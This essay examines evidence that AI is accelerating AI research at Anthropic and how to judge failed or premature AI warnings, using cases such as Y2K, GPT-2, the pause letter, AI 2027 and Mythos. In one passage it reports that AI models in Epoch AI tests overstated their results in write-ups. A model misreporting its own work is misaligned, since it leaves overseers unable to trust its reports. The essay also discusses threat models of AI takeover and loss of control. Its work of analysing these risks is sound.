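Self-reported productivity gains are weak evidence of AI acceleration. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, AI would be as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

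The twelvefold boost that Anthropic staff reported in October is weak evidence for a warning. It is the average answer in informal polls where staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, a workplace messaging service. METR treated the results as very loose evidence, and they concern staff's own work, not how much sooner the company finishes a better model.

One interview gives a more concrete reason to think AI helps. A researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. AI could speed up progress this way, and a company could check whether it does by counting experiments and recording how many led to improvements.

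METR's overall guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit and would alone have raised the pace to 1.8. A holder who says AI has doubled the pace of progress is therefore claiming slightly more than METR's central figures support. The word "plausibly" in Anthropic's policy allows for this.

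Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR used to weigh the competing causes. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

One reason to give that judgement considerable weight is that METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept sole control of its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. But METR admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Outsiders can reasonably accept that AI is probably the main cause of the recent acceleration, but they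 have little basis for deciding whether its share is closer to 50% or 90%.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

The most worrying claim is that each gain will make the next one come sooner. Cotra's argument for taking it seriously starts from an estimate that AI must already be speeding up researchers roughly tenfold.

Let *c* be the yearly contribution to progress from more computing power for training and *m* the yearly contribution from better methods, in units that can be added together. Progress used to run at *m* + *c*. If it doubles while computing power grows as before, methods must now contribute

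2(*m* + *c*) − *c* = 2*m* + *c*

If computing power and methods used to contribute equally, methods must improve three times as fast as before. If computing power used to contribute half as much as methods, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Cotra then treats labour and computing power for experiments as equally important, so the rate of improvement varies with the square root of labour. This gives a four- to ninefold boost to labour, which Cotra raises to about tenfold because easy ideas run out.

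A tenfold boost in this sense is much larger than the gain from having ten times as many staff, because large teams lose time to coordination. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. If computing power and methods previously contributed equally, those figures imply that labour was boosted about 2.6 times or 25 times, before accounting for easy ideas running out. The result also depends on the square-root assumption. If labour counted for one-third of research output and computing power for two-thirds, tripling the rate of improvement would take 27 times as much labour instead of nine.

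The calculated boost of about ten is close to the twelvefold figure in the staff polls, but this agreement, which Cotra finds striking, adds little to the case for either. The calculation could have produced anything from less than three to more than 25, so it would have been compatible with almost any result the polls were likely to give.

Even if the tenfold figure is right, it describes only the present. For acceleration to compound, better models must increase the boost faster than its effect shrinks as easy ideas run out. Suppose progress that used to take 12 months now takes six. If the next equal amount takes three months, the one after that a month and a half, and so on, the total time never exceeds a year however much progress is made, which is why extrapolations can reach superintelligence so quickly. If each step instead takes 80% as long as the one before, the total stays under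 30 months. If every step takes six months, progress remains twice as fast as before but doesn't speed up further.

METR's index data can't distinguish well between a lasting but constant speed-up and compounding acceleration, because they cover only a year of faster progress. METR fitted one steeper line to that year, as would suit a constant speed-up. dprkay suspects progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double the old rate only recently. If so, the line is bending upwards, as it would if acceleration were compounding. But dprkay also says the pattern may be noise.

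Published estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, that the figure in a later system card was about 1.7, and that METR then estimated 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, the last increase came from including more unreleased models, so it could reflect better information about the same trend rather than compounding.

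According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so the public has the conclusion without the evidence. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. That forecast assumes the current trend in automation will continue through the parts of research that AI now does worst.

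### What Epoch AI's tests rebut

Epoch AI tested some of those parts directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

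Epoch AI then gave six recent models tasks from its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also had trouble identifying the most important findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

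These results are strong evidence against the claim that public models can already replace researchers, but much weaker evidence against METR's estimate, which mainly concerns people working with AI. A model that can't invent a good training method may still let a researcher test five ideas in the time one used to take. If the researcher discards the bad ones, progress speeds up even though the model's judgement is poor.

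The tests also used less computing power than a leading company might. From a chart published by OpenAI, dprkay estimates that a researcher there at the 90th percentile of AI use was spending about $7,500 a day on it by mid-August. Epoch AI budgeted only thousands of dollars for an entire research problem. Leading companies also have stronger, unreleased models.

The tests give some reason to doubt that acceleration will soon compound without limit. As AI takes over routine work, the pace of research depends more on choosing good problems and recognising failure, which the models did badly. If people still have to do these tasks, they will limit how much research can speed up. But the two tests were run at nearly the same time, so they can't show how quickly models are improving at these tasks, and a weakness found in November could disappear in the next generation of models.

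In the November test, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 65% and 82% on Epoch AI's own work, although they roughly tie on its capability index. If two models with similar index scores can differ that much on practical tasks, a doubling in the growth of index scores may correspond to a larger or smaller change in useful research ability.

### Matching the evidence to the request

The following standard is an inference from the evidence of 2026, and no developer or government has adopted it. It follows the cost-loss rule, under which a warning is worthwhile at a lower probability of danger when the recommended response is less burdensome.

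| Request | Evidence of a speed-up | Evidence that AI is the cause | Evidence of compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closer inspection** | One credible measure | AI is a possible cause | None needed |
| **Confidential notice to government** | At least two kinds of measure, under most reasonable baselines | AI is a probable cause after checks on computing power, model size, training methods and hiring | A plausible path, with an estimate of how soon |
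| **Public alarm** | Confirmation by outsiders who have seen all the evidence | Confirmation by the same outsiders | AI's contribution has grown over several models, and no bottleneck seems likely to stop it soon |

Public alarm here means telling people that runaway progress is near enough to justify drastic action, such as halting development. A developer that finds a speed-up of about 1.9 can publish the figure, its range and the main alternative explanations without making that claim.

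By August at the latest, the evidence justified closer inspection. Anthropic had an indicator at 1.97 and tests that no longer measured improvement, and it privately thought the true figure might exceed two. Inspection was the right remedy because the main uncertainty was about evidence Anthropic already had. METR's study provided much of what was needed, though METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

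The case for confidential notice to government was strong by November. METR had several kinds of evidence, had ruled out faster growth in training computation, and judged that AI was probably the main cause. Officials could have received the redacted material without rival developers seeing it, so Anthropic's stated reason for withholding it would not have applied. Anyone holding the evidence could reasonably have given notice in August, when the evidence on cause was weaker but a doubling already seemed plausible. Governments need time to find people who can interpret such evidence, and an early private notice would have done them little harm if the speed-up turned out to be only 1.4.

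The public evidence from 2026 does not meet the standard for public alarm. It supports the claims that progress has sped up and that AI probably played a role, but the claim that the gains are compounding rests on one year of data, a sensitive calculation and redacted analysis. The redacted evidence might be strong enough to meet the standard. If it is, Anthropic or an evaluator with full access should say so and let a second group of outsiders check the same material. Outsiders who can't see it should not assume that it confirms the most alarming interpretation.

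Under this standard, proof of compounding could come too late to act on if several models have to show a growing contribution from AI and each takes a few months to build. The standard should therefore depend on how much time remains to intervene. A holder who expects the next model to do most of the work on its successor should not wait for two more models to confirm the trend. Earlier confidential notice reduces this problem by giving officials time to put inspectors and legal powers in place, so they can respond much faster to a public alarm.

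If an evaluator notifies officials confidentially, they may do nothing and the public will never know. To guard against this, the evaluator could agree in advance to announce, after a fixed period, that it had given notice, without revealing the evidence. Legislators and journalists could then ask what the government had done.

A company whose private evidence can't justify public alarm also needs to avoid implying that there is nothing to worry about. In August, Anthropic could have said publicly that its best indicator was close to two and more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might still be above two. This would have conveyed its private view without revealing how it trains its models.

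## When an unfulfilled AI warning counts as a mistake

A false alarm about AI isn't always a mistake. The warner may have misread the evidence, or may have read it correctly and described a risk that happened not to come about. People have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and critics accuse them of crying wolf because none has happened, but that alone doesn't show that they misread the evidence.

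Suppose an engineer warns a town about its dam, and a year later the dam is still standing. Any of five things may have happened.

| Case | What happened | Was the engineer wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| **False claim** | The engineer misread a gauge and reported a crack that wasn't there | Yes |
| **Correct but too early** | The engineer said the dam would fail within a year, and it fails after three | About the date, not the danger |
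| **Low-probability risk** | The engineer gave a 10% chance of failure, and the dam held | One outcome can't tell |
| **Averted harm** | The operators lowered the water because of the warning | Perhaps not, but this is hard to prove |
| **Too vague to test** | The engineer said the dam "could pose serious risks" | Nobody can tell |

An engineer who misreads a gauge deserves less trust next time. How much a wrong date in a warning matters depends on what people did because of it. Predicting a flood two years too early does little harm if the town responds by reinforcing the dam, but the date matters a great deal if everyone moves away for a year and returns in time for the flood.

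A vague warning shouldn't raise or lower the credibility of the person who gives it, whatever happens afterward. "The dam could pose serious risks" is compatible with a flood, a small leak or a century without problems.

### Averted harm and the year 2000 bug

Many twentieth-century programs stored only the last two digits of each year, so they were liable to treat 2000 as 1900. People feared failures in banks, hospitals, power grids and even nuclear early-warning systems. Programmers had been working on the problem for years before most of the public heard of it, and governments and companies spent billions on repairs. January 1, 2000 then passed with few serious failures. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated.

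The quiet New Year in 2000 doesn't settle whether the Y2K bug had been dangerous, because both sides would have expected it. Suppose there was a 90% chance of a quiet night if the bug was dangerous but repaired, and a 99% chance if it was never very dangerous. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now give the second a probability of 52%, up from 50%.

A better test would compare countries that prepared heavily for Y2K with countries that prepared less. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia did much less than the United States and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs answer that these countries depended less on computers, or used imported software that its makers had already corrected. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs.

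Programmers could check for faults directly by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program and seeing whether it failed. Such tests could prove that a fault was real, but not how much harm it would have done. A payroll program that printed "1900" on payslips would have been a nuisance, while one that stopped paying people would have been a serious problem. So the warning was right about the fault, but how much harm the repairs averted remains uncertain.

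Whether a warning was a mistake also depends on when someone gave it. In the mid-1990s, most of the repairs had not yet been done. By late 1999, governments were fairly confident that no disaster would occur, so anyone still predicting the collapse of civilisation was ignoring better evidence.

### What it proves when nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster gives ten independent events a 10% chance each, and none of them happens. This may look like ten mistakes. But if the probabilities were right, each event had a 90% chance of not happening, and the chance that none would happen was

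0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If a calibrated forecaster gives ten independent events a 10% chance each, there is a 35% chance that none of them will happen. If each event has a 30% chance, that figure falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Ten events that don't happen are therefore strong evidence against the 30% forecasts but weak evidence against the 10% ones.

One unfulfilled warning is weak evidence against a forecaster, but the evidence accumulates. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance, a rival gives each a 1% chance, and none of them happens. Under the rival's figures, the chance of that result was 90%. An audience that began with equal confidence in the two forecasters should now think it about 72% likely that the rival's figures are right. After only the first event failed to happen, it should have moved from 50% to 52%.

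The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, but the events that AI warnings predict rarely are. Suppose ten warnings all depend on one assumption, such as that AI agents will soon be able to work unsupervised for weeks. If the assumption has a one-in-three chance of being right, and each event has a 30% chance if it is, then each event still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance that none happens rises from 35% to 68%, because none can happen if the assumption is wrong. Ten failures that share a wrong assumption are therefore closer to one failure than to ten separate ones.

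If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the record can only contain unfulfilled warnings. That none has come true so far is some evidence against people who thought extinction was likely by now, but very little against people who gave it a small chance.

### GPT-2 and the pause letter

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. The company added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the announcement, although critics often attribute it to OpenAI. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an article urging the company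 to publish the model, associated the phrase with media coverage.

OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model nine months later. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had described a possible harm and admitted its doubts, so this was mainly a risk that did not materialize.

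OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model probably didn't avert much harm either. A version half the size was already public, and people in a Cornell University survey gave its text a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the full model. If nobody was visibly misusing the smaller model, releasing the larger one sooner would probably not have changed much. OpenAI did acknowledge that it could not know about every threat.

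As a warning about language models in general, the announcement was correct but early. Later models made convincing fake text very cheap to produce, and fraudsters and propagandists have used them. The delay also did little harm, so under the cost-loss rule even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. EFF, a digital rights group, made a fairer complaint in 2019 when it objected to "hinting about dangers without backing them up". Outsiders couldn't judge the risk without better evidence, whether or not OpenAI was right to wait.

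The best-known warning of 2023 made even fewer testable claims. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, more than 31,000 signatories asked AI companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They warned that advanced AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity" and expressed several of their fears as questions, including "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

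The letter posed its warning as a question and gave no date or probability for any catastrophe, so it is too vague to test as a forecast. Civilisation survived without the pause, but the signatories had not predicted otherwise.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" is easier to judge as a proposal. The signatories quoted an OpenAI statement that independent review before training future systems might become important at some point, and answered, "That point is now." They were arguably too early, because GPT-4's immediate successors did not cause a catastrophe. But they can reply that people should work out safety rules before they need them. Because no pause took place, nobody knows whether six months of safety work in 2023 would have been useful in 2026 or achieved nothing.

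A proposal for strict rules can be a precaution against a possible disaster, but many people treat it as a prediction that disaster will happen without them. Someone who wants a fence around a cliff isn't predicting that the next visitor will fall off. Critics of the pause letter would do better to argue that a pause was too burdensome or that the danger was still distant.

### The AI 2027 scenario

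*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is much easier to test. It describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and it includes figures that others can check.

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a confident prediction, but 2027 was only the authors' most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of happening, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027 itself, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

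The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) record how two of their authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, changed their median forecasts for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| **April 2025** | 2028 | 2031 |
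| **November 2025** | 2030 | 2035 |
| **January 2026** | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| **April 2026** | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When the forecasts moved later, newspapers presented the change as a delay in humanity's destruction, as in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project complained that several articles had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the revision look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years. But the team admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and it should have expected readers to remember the year it put in its title.

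In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. At that point, it was fair to judge the scenario right about the direction but too early.

The evidence changed again in November, when METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to the speed of progress five months ahead of the scenario. On this measure, the forecasters whom newspapers had mocked as alarmist had underestimated the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

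All the forecasters now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These forecasts could prove wrong too, since they rely heavily on METR's uncertain estimate. Their median dates moved more than two years later and then came back within 20 months, so they are a poor basis for any plan that needs an exact date. But forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, and keeping the old date to look consistent would be worse.

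The scenario's main predictions can't have failed yet, because 2027 hasn't begun. If the year ends without an AI able to replace a company's researchers, that will count against the forecast, though not decisively, because the prediction was qualified with "probably". The forecast also assumes that governments and companies won't deliberately slow AI development by a substantial amount. If they do, the forecast will no longer apply, and people may argue about whether harm was averted, as they did after New Year 2000.

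Others have since given shorter deadlines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months. If "potential" means a 5% chance, a quiet 2027 is the expected result, but if it means 60%, a quiet 2027 would be a serious failure of the forecast. Anyone who repeats such a warning should include the probability along with the date.

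### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. It attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". According to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), the company said the model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread.

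This warning combined a claim about what the model could do with a claim about the harm that might follow. Outsiders could check the claim about capability. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measured how well a model can exploit a known flaw. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes an improvement over earlier models, especially on simulated multi-step attacks.

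The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false positives. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

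The claim about harm is much harder to judge. Sceptics argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview and that its release had not led to a disaster. If the models were equal, this would be a useful comparison, like the one between countries that did and did not prepare for the Y2K bug. But some of the tests used to compare them were run on an early version of Mythos Preview, and others were too easy to show a difference between the two models. On Epoch AI's combined measure, GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of the trend.

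Many security professionals accepted that the model was an advance but objected to the size of the reaction. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, told reporters that the response was "not substantiated by what we actually know" about how such abilities work in practice. Another expert, who had early access, said that people could already find more flaws with AI than they could handle, and that checking and repairing them was the harder problem. But Google said in May that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown flaw for a planned mass attack. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cites a US official for the finding in its title, so at least some important systems needed repair.

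Anthropic's warning was therefore right about exploiting flaws but possibly overstated about finding them. Nobody can say how much harm the restriction averted. After critics had accused him of alarmism, Wiblin answered the title question of *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* with "I'm 50/50 on that", which is reasonable given the public evidence. A better estimate would require knowing which of the repaired flaws attackers would otherwise have found, and how soon.

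### The charge of crying wolf

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, said in late 2024 that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". The charge is weak in that form because few advocates had said those systems would end the world, but a better version doesn't require anyone to have made a false claim.

In 2023, leading scientists and company heads endorsed public statements about the risk of extinction from AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who is himself worried about AI, cautioned that year that this success might have come too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away. If so, people in 2028 would have seen AI's ordinary benefits and harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed, and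 leaders would be hardest to persuade just as the danger became acute.

Careful wording only partly protects against this. A scientist may say "possibly within 20 years, though I'm very unsure", but the audience may remember only that a famous scientist was frightened. Headlines about *AI 2027* turned a range of dates into a single deadline. Experiments also suggest that false alarms make people at least a little less responsive to later warnings, even when they know the forecasts are uncertain.

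Some advocates have also asked for strict rules too early. In 2023, The Future Society, a respected non-profit, proposed outside audits and tight security for models trained with at least 10²³ operations. It thought a badly misaligned model at that level might threaten humanity's existence. Meta had already published a model above that level for anyone to download. The proposal wasn't a prediction, but a legislator could reasonably wonder whether the next threshold would be any better.

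Critics can add that the five cases can be used to excuse any failed warning. If nothing happens, the warner can say that the danger was improbable, that it is still coming, or that the warning prevented it. Someone who chooses among these explanations only afterwards can never be shown to be wrong. The best answer to this serious objection is for warners to state a probability and a date in advance.

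Defenders of AI safety advocates reply that very few specific warnings have failed. In late 2024, one defender asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that clearly qualified. This is only modest evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many were probably sympathetic. But critics who accuse advocates of raising false alarms seldom quote a failed prediction, although one would help their case. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, said in 2023 that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure until 2043.

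This reply is weaker than it sounds if few warnings failed because few contained testable claims. The pause letter, for example, can't be counted as either a failed or a successful prediction. Defenders can show that the charge of repeated false predictions is mostly unfair, but they would need dated predictions that came true to show that advocates are good at judging danger.

A second reply is that visible progress protects the credibility of early warners. Even if extinction-level AI were 20 or 30 years away, the systems of 2033 would be far more capable than those of 2023, and people might conclude that the early warners had seen something important. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted this as a strong counterargument. But progress could also have the opposite effect, because people who use helpful AI every day without harm may decide that the pessimists nearly deprived them of something wonderful.

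Events since 2023 favour the defenders so far. AI has improved quickly, and the long delay that Ó hÉigeartaigh feared now looks less likely. But the most important danger, loss of control over AI, has not occurred, and rapid progress doesn't prove that it will. One advocate who rejected the charge in early 2025 accepted that it would become fair if AI able to disempower humanity had not appeared within ten years, a standard that critics and defenders could both use.

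### Why a large audience is not evidence

Attention to warnings from people who resigned from AI companies has not followed the steady decline one might expect if advocates had already exhausted the public's trust. Lichtenberg (2026) compared three posts by these former employees in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

| Who resigned | When | Views |
|---|---|---|
| **Jan Leike, OpenAI** | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
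| **Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic** | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| **Jacob Coxon, Anthropic** | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", and Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The warnings are broadly similar, and Coxon was less senior than some of the people who had warned before him. Nothing in the posts obviously explains why one reached a hundred times as many views as another within seven months.

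A view means only that a post appeared on a screen. The person may have believed it, laughed at it or scrolled past, and the same person can count more than once. So view counts don't prove that people had grown tired of warnings when Sharma drew a small audience, or that they trusted Coxon when he drew a huge one.

According to Lichtenberg, public opinion had also turned against data centres in early 2026, and by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about electricity prices. Many of those who shared Coxon's post may already have disliked AI companies for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

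The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe another way a claim can spread, which they call an availability cascade. As people repeat a belief, it comes to seem more plausible because others keep encountering it. Each new believer makes the next one more likely. As Lichtenberg notes, this can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one, so a cascade isn't evidence for or against the claim.

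Repetition can make a claim seem better supported than it is. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and anyone who examines the evidence reaches the right conclusion 60% of the time. If three people examine it independently and all endorse it, the chance that it is true rises to 77%. If only the first examines it and the other two copy that endorsement, an onlooker still sees three endorsements, but the chance is only 60%, and more copies would not raise it.

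Some of Coxon's support was better evidence than that. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Both could compare the account with what they knew from their own work, though colleagues who share an office and internal documents are not fully independent witnesses. Hubinger's figure also shows the limits of judging a warning by later events. If his estimate is close to 10%, he thinks extinction by 2036 is unlikely, so a decade without it would barely count against him.

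A warning's reach matters to people who give later warnings. If millions of people remember Coxon's post as a failed prediction, the next employee to resign with a warning may have to answer for it, even though Coxon gave no date.

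## How to keep credibility after a wrong warning

After a warning fails, people may doubt the warner's competence, honesty or sense of proportion, and they may doubt one without doubting the others. An evaluator who misreads a chart and reports a doubling that never took place has made an error of competence. A company that hides a test result that contradicts its warning has been dishonest, even if the warning comes true. A researcher who correctly puts a danger at 2% and then demands a year's halt to development may be able and honest, but officials may stop listening because they expect the next demand to be just as disruptive.

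A reputation for honesty is the easiest of the three to lose, because honest people seldom hide evidence, whereas competent people are often wrong. Suppose an audience is 80% sure that a warner is competent and equally sure that the warner is honest. If competent forecasters get a certain kind of call wrong 40% of the time and incompetent ones 60%, one wrong call lowers the audience's confidence in the warner's competence to 73%. If honest warners conceal contrary evidence 2% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, one discovered concealment lowers confidence in the warner's honesty to 17%. So a warner who covers up a mistake risks losing far more trust than one who admits it.

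### Stating a probability

The wording of a warning determines what people can later call a mistake. One slow year refutes "AI progress will triple in speed this year", but not "There is a 30% chance that AI progress will triple in speed this year". People can still check a series of such statements by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events happen.

Roulston and Smith recommended giving probabilities because listeners face different costs. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found that a probability also makes people more likely to act on a warning after earlier ones have failed. In their experiment, 240 students played a game of 100 rounds. Players started each round with 150 tokens and could either risk losing 100 of them or pay to avoid the risk, which cost 25 tokens for half the players and 75 for the rest. The players knew that the chance of a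 loss varied from round to round and would average 50%.

One group received no further information. Each round, the other groups received the exact probability, a recommendation to pay or take the risk, or both. The recommendation followed the cost-loss rule, which meant paying when the probability was above 25% or 75%, depending on the player's cost.

Without advice, a player who wants to maximise average winnings should always pay if paying costs 25 and never pay if it costs 75. Advice is useful when it tells players to do the opposite, which Bolton and Katok call taking the "siren action". The table shows how often players made the best choice.

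| Advice | Change course: pay 75 | Change course: stop paying 25 | Carry on: don't pay 75 | Carry on: pay 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 22% | 28% | 77% | 70% |
| **Probability** | 88% | 94% | 81% | 78% |
| **Recommendation** | 62% | 68% | 86% | 87% |
| **Both** | 82% | 91% | 83% | 83% |

Recommendations without numbers worked best when the right choice was to carry on as usual, perhaps because an instruction is easier to follow than a number. They worked much less well when players needed to change course, which is the purpose of most warnings.

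Bolton and Katok attribute much of this difference to the cry-wolf effect. An unqualified recommendation to pay sounds certain, so it looks like a blunder if no loss follows. A player who was told "80%" already knew that one such round in five would pass without a loss. Showing players the probability reduced the loss of trust but did not prevent it. In Bolton and Katok's statistical model, other things being equal, each earlier wrong forecast cut the odds that a player would change course when advised to by about 9% with bare recommendations and about 5% when players saw the probability.

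The game differs somewhat from the fable because Bolton and Katok counted both misses and false alarms as wrong forecasts. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as one of their benchmark figures implies, players whose protection cost 75 would have seen about 28 misses and only three false alarms in 100 rounds. Their distrust of advice to pay probably came mainly from losses they had suffered after advice to take the risk. Players whose protection cost 25 would have seen about three misses and 28 false alarms, but for them, departing from their usual choice meant giving up protection. In both versions, players who lost faith in the forecasts returned to their usual choice.

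The stakes were also tiny, with 100 tokens worth ten cents, and the probabilities were exactly right by design. LeClerc and Joslyn partly address the objection about exact probabilities. Their road-salting experiment used historical forecasts from two cities in Washington State, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Participants who were also told the chance of a freeze followed the advice more and made better decisions.

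A probability of AI acceleration has to come from judgement, so a holder should say what it is based on. The holder should also recommend what to do about it. In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, written for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed more than 200 studies of warnings. They called it inadequate to describe a risk without telling people how to protect themselves, and said most people won't follow an instruction unless they hear the reason for it and it makes sense. This favours giving both a probability and a recommendation. In Bolton and Katok's game, giving both did nearly as well in every column as whichever of the two did better alone.

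### Withdrawing a warning

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency told people across the state by phone and television that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was "not a drill". There was no missile. The employee who sent the alert said he had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told the US Senate on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission that the recording that started the exercise included the word "exercise" three times, but also the sentence "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The agency let one person send such an alert without anyone else's approval.

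The agency informed the governor of the mistake at 8:09, two minutes after the alert, but didn't tell the public until 8:20, on Twitter and Facebook. The governor passed the message on at 8:24 and blamed the delay on not knowing his Twitter password, according to MPR News (2018). The agency didn't send a correction through the alert system until 8:45. Someone who had received the alert by phone and didn't look at social media could have spent 38 minutes waiting for a missile. Some people reported lingering symptoms of traumatic stress.

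Confusion about who could send the correction caused part of the delay. State officials initially said they needed FEMA's authorisation and waited until they had reached the agency, but they needed no permission, as Civil Beat (2018) reported from a federal inspector general's review. The exercise checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. The Federal Communications Commission concluded that the state agency's "lack of preparation" was largely responsible for the delay, as Maui Now reported.

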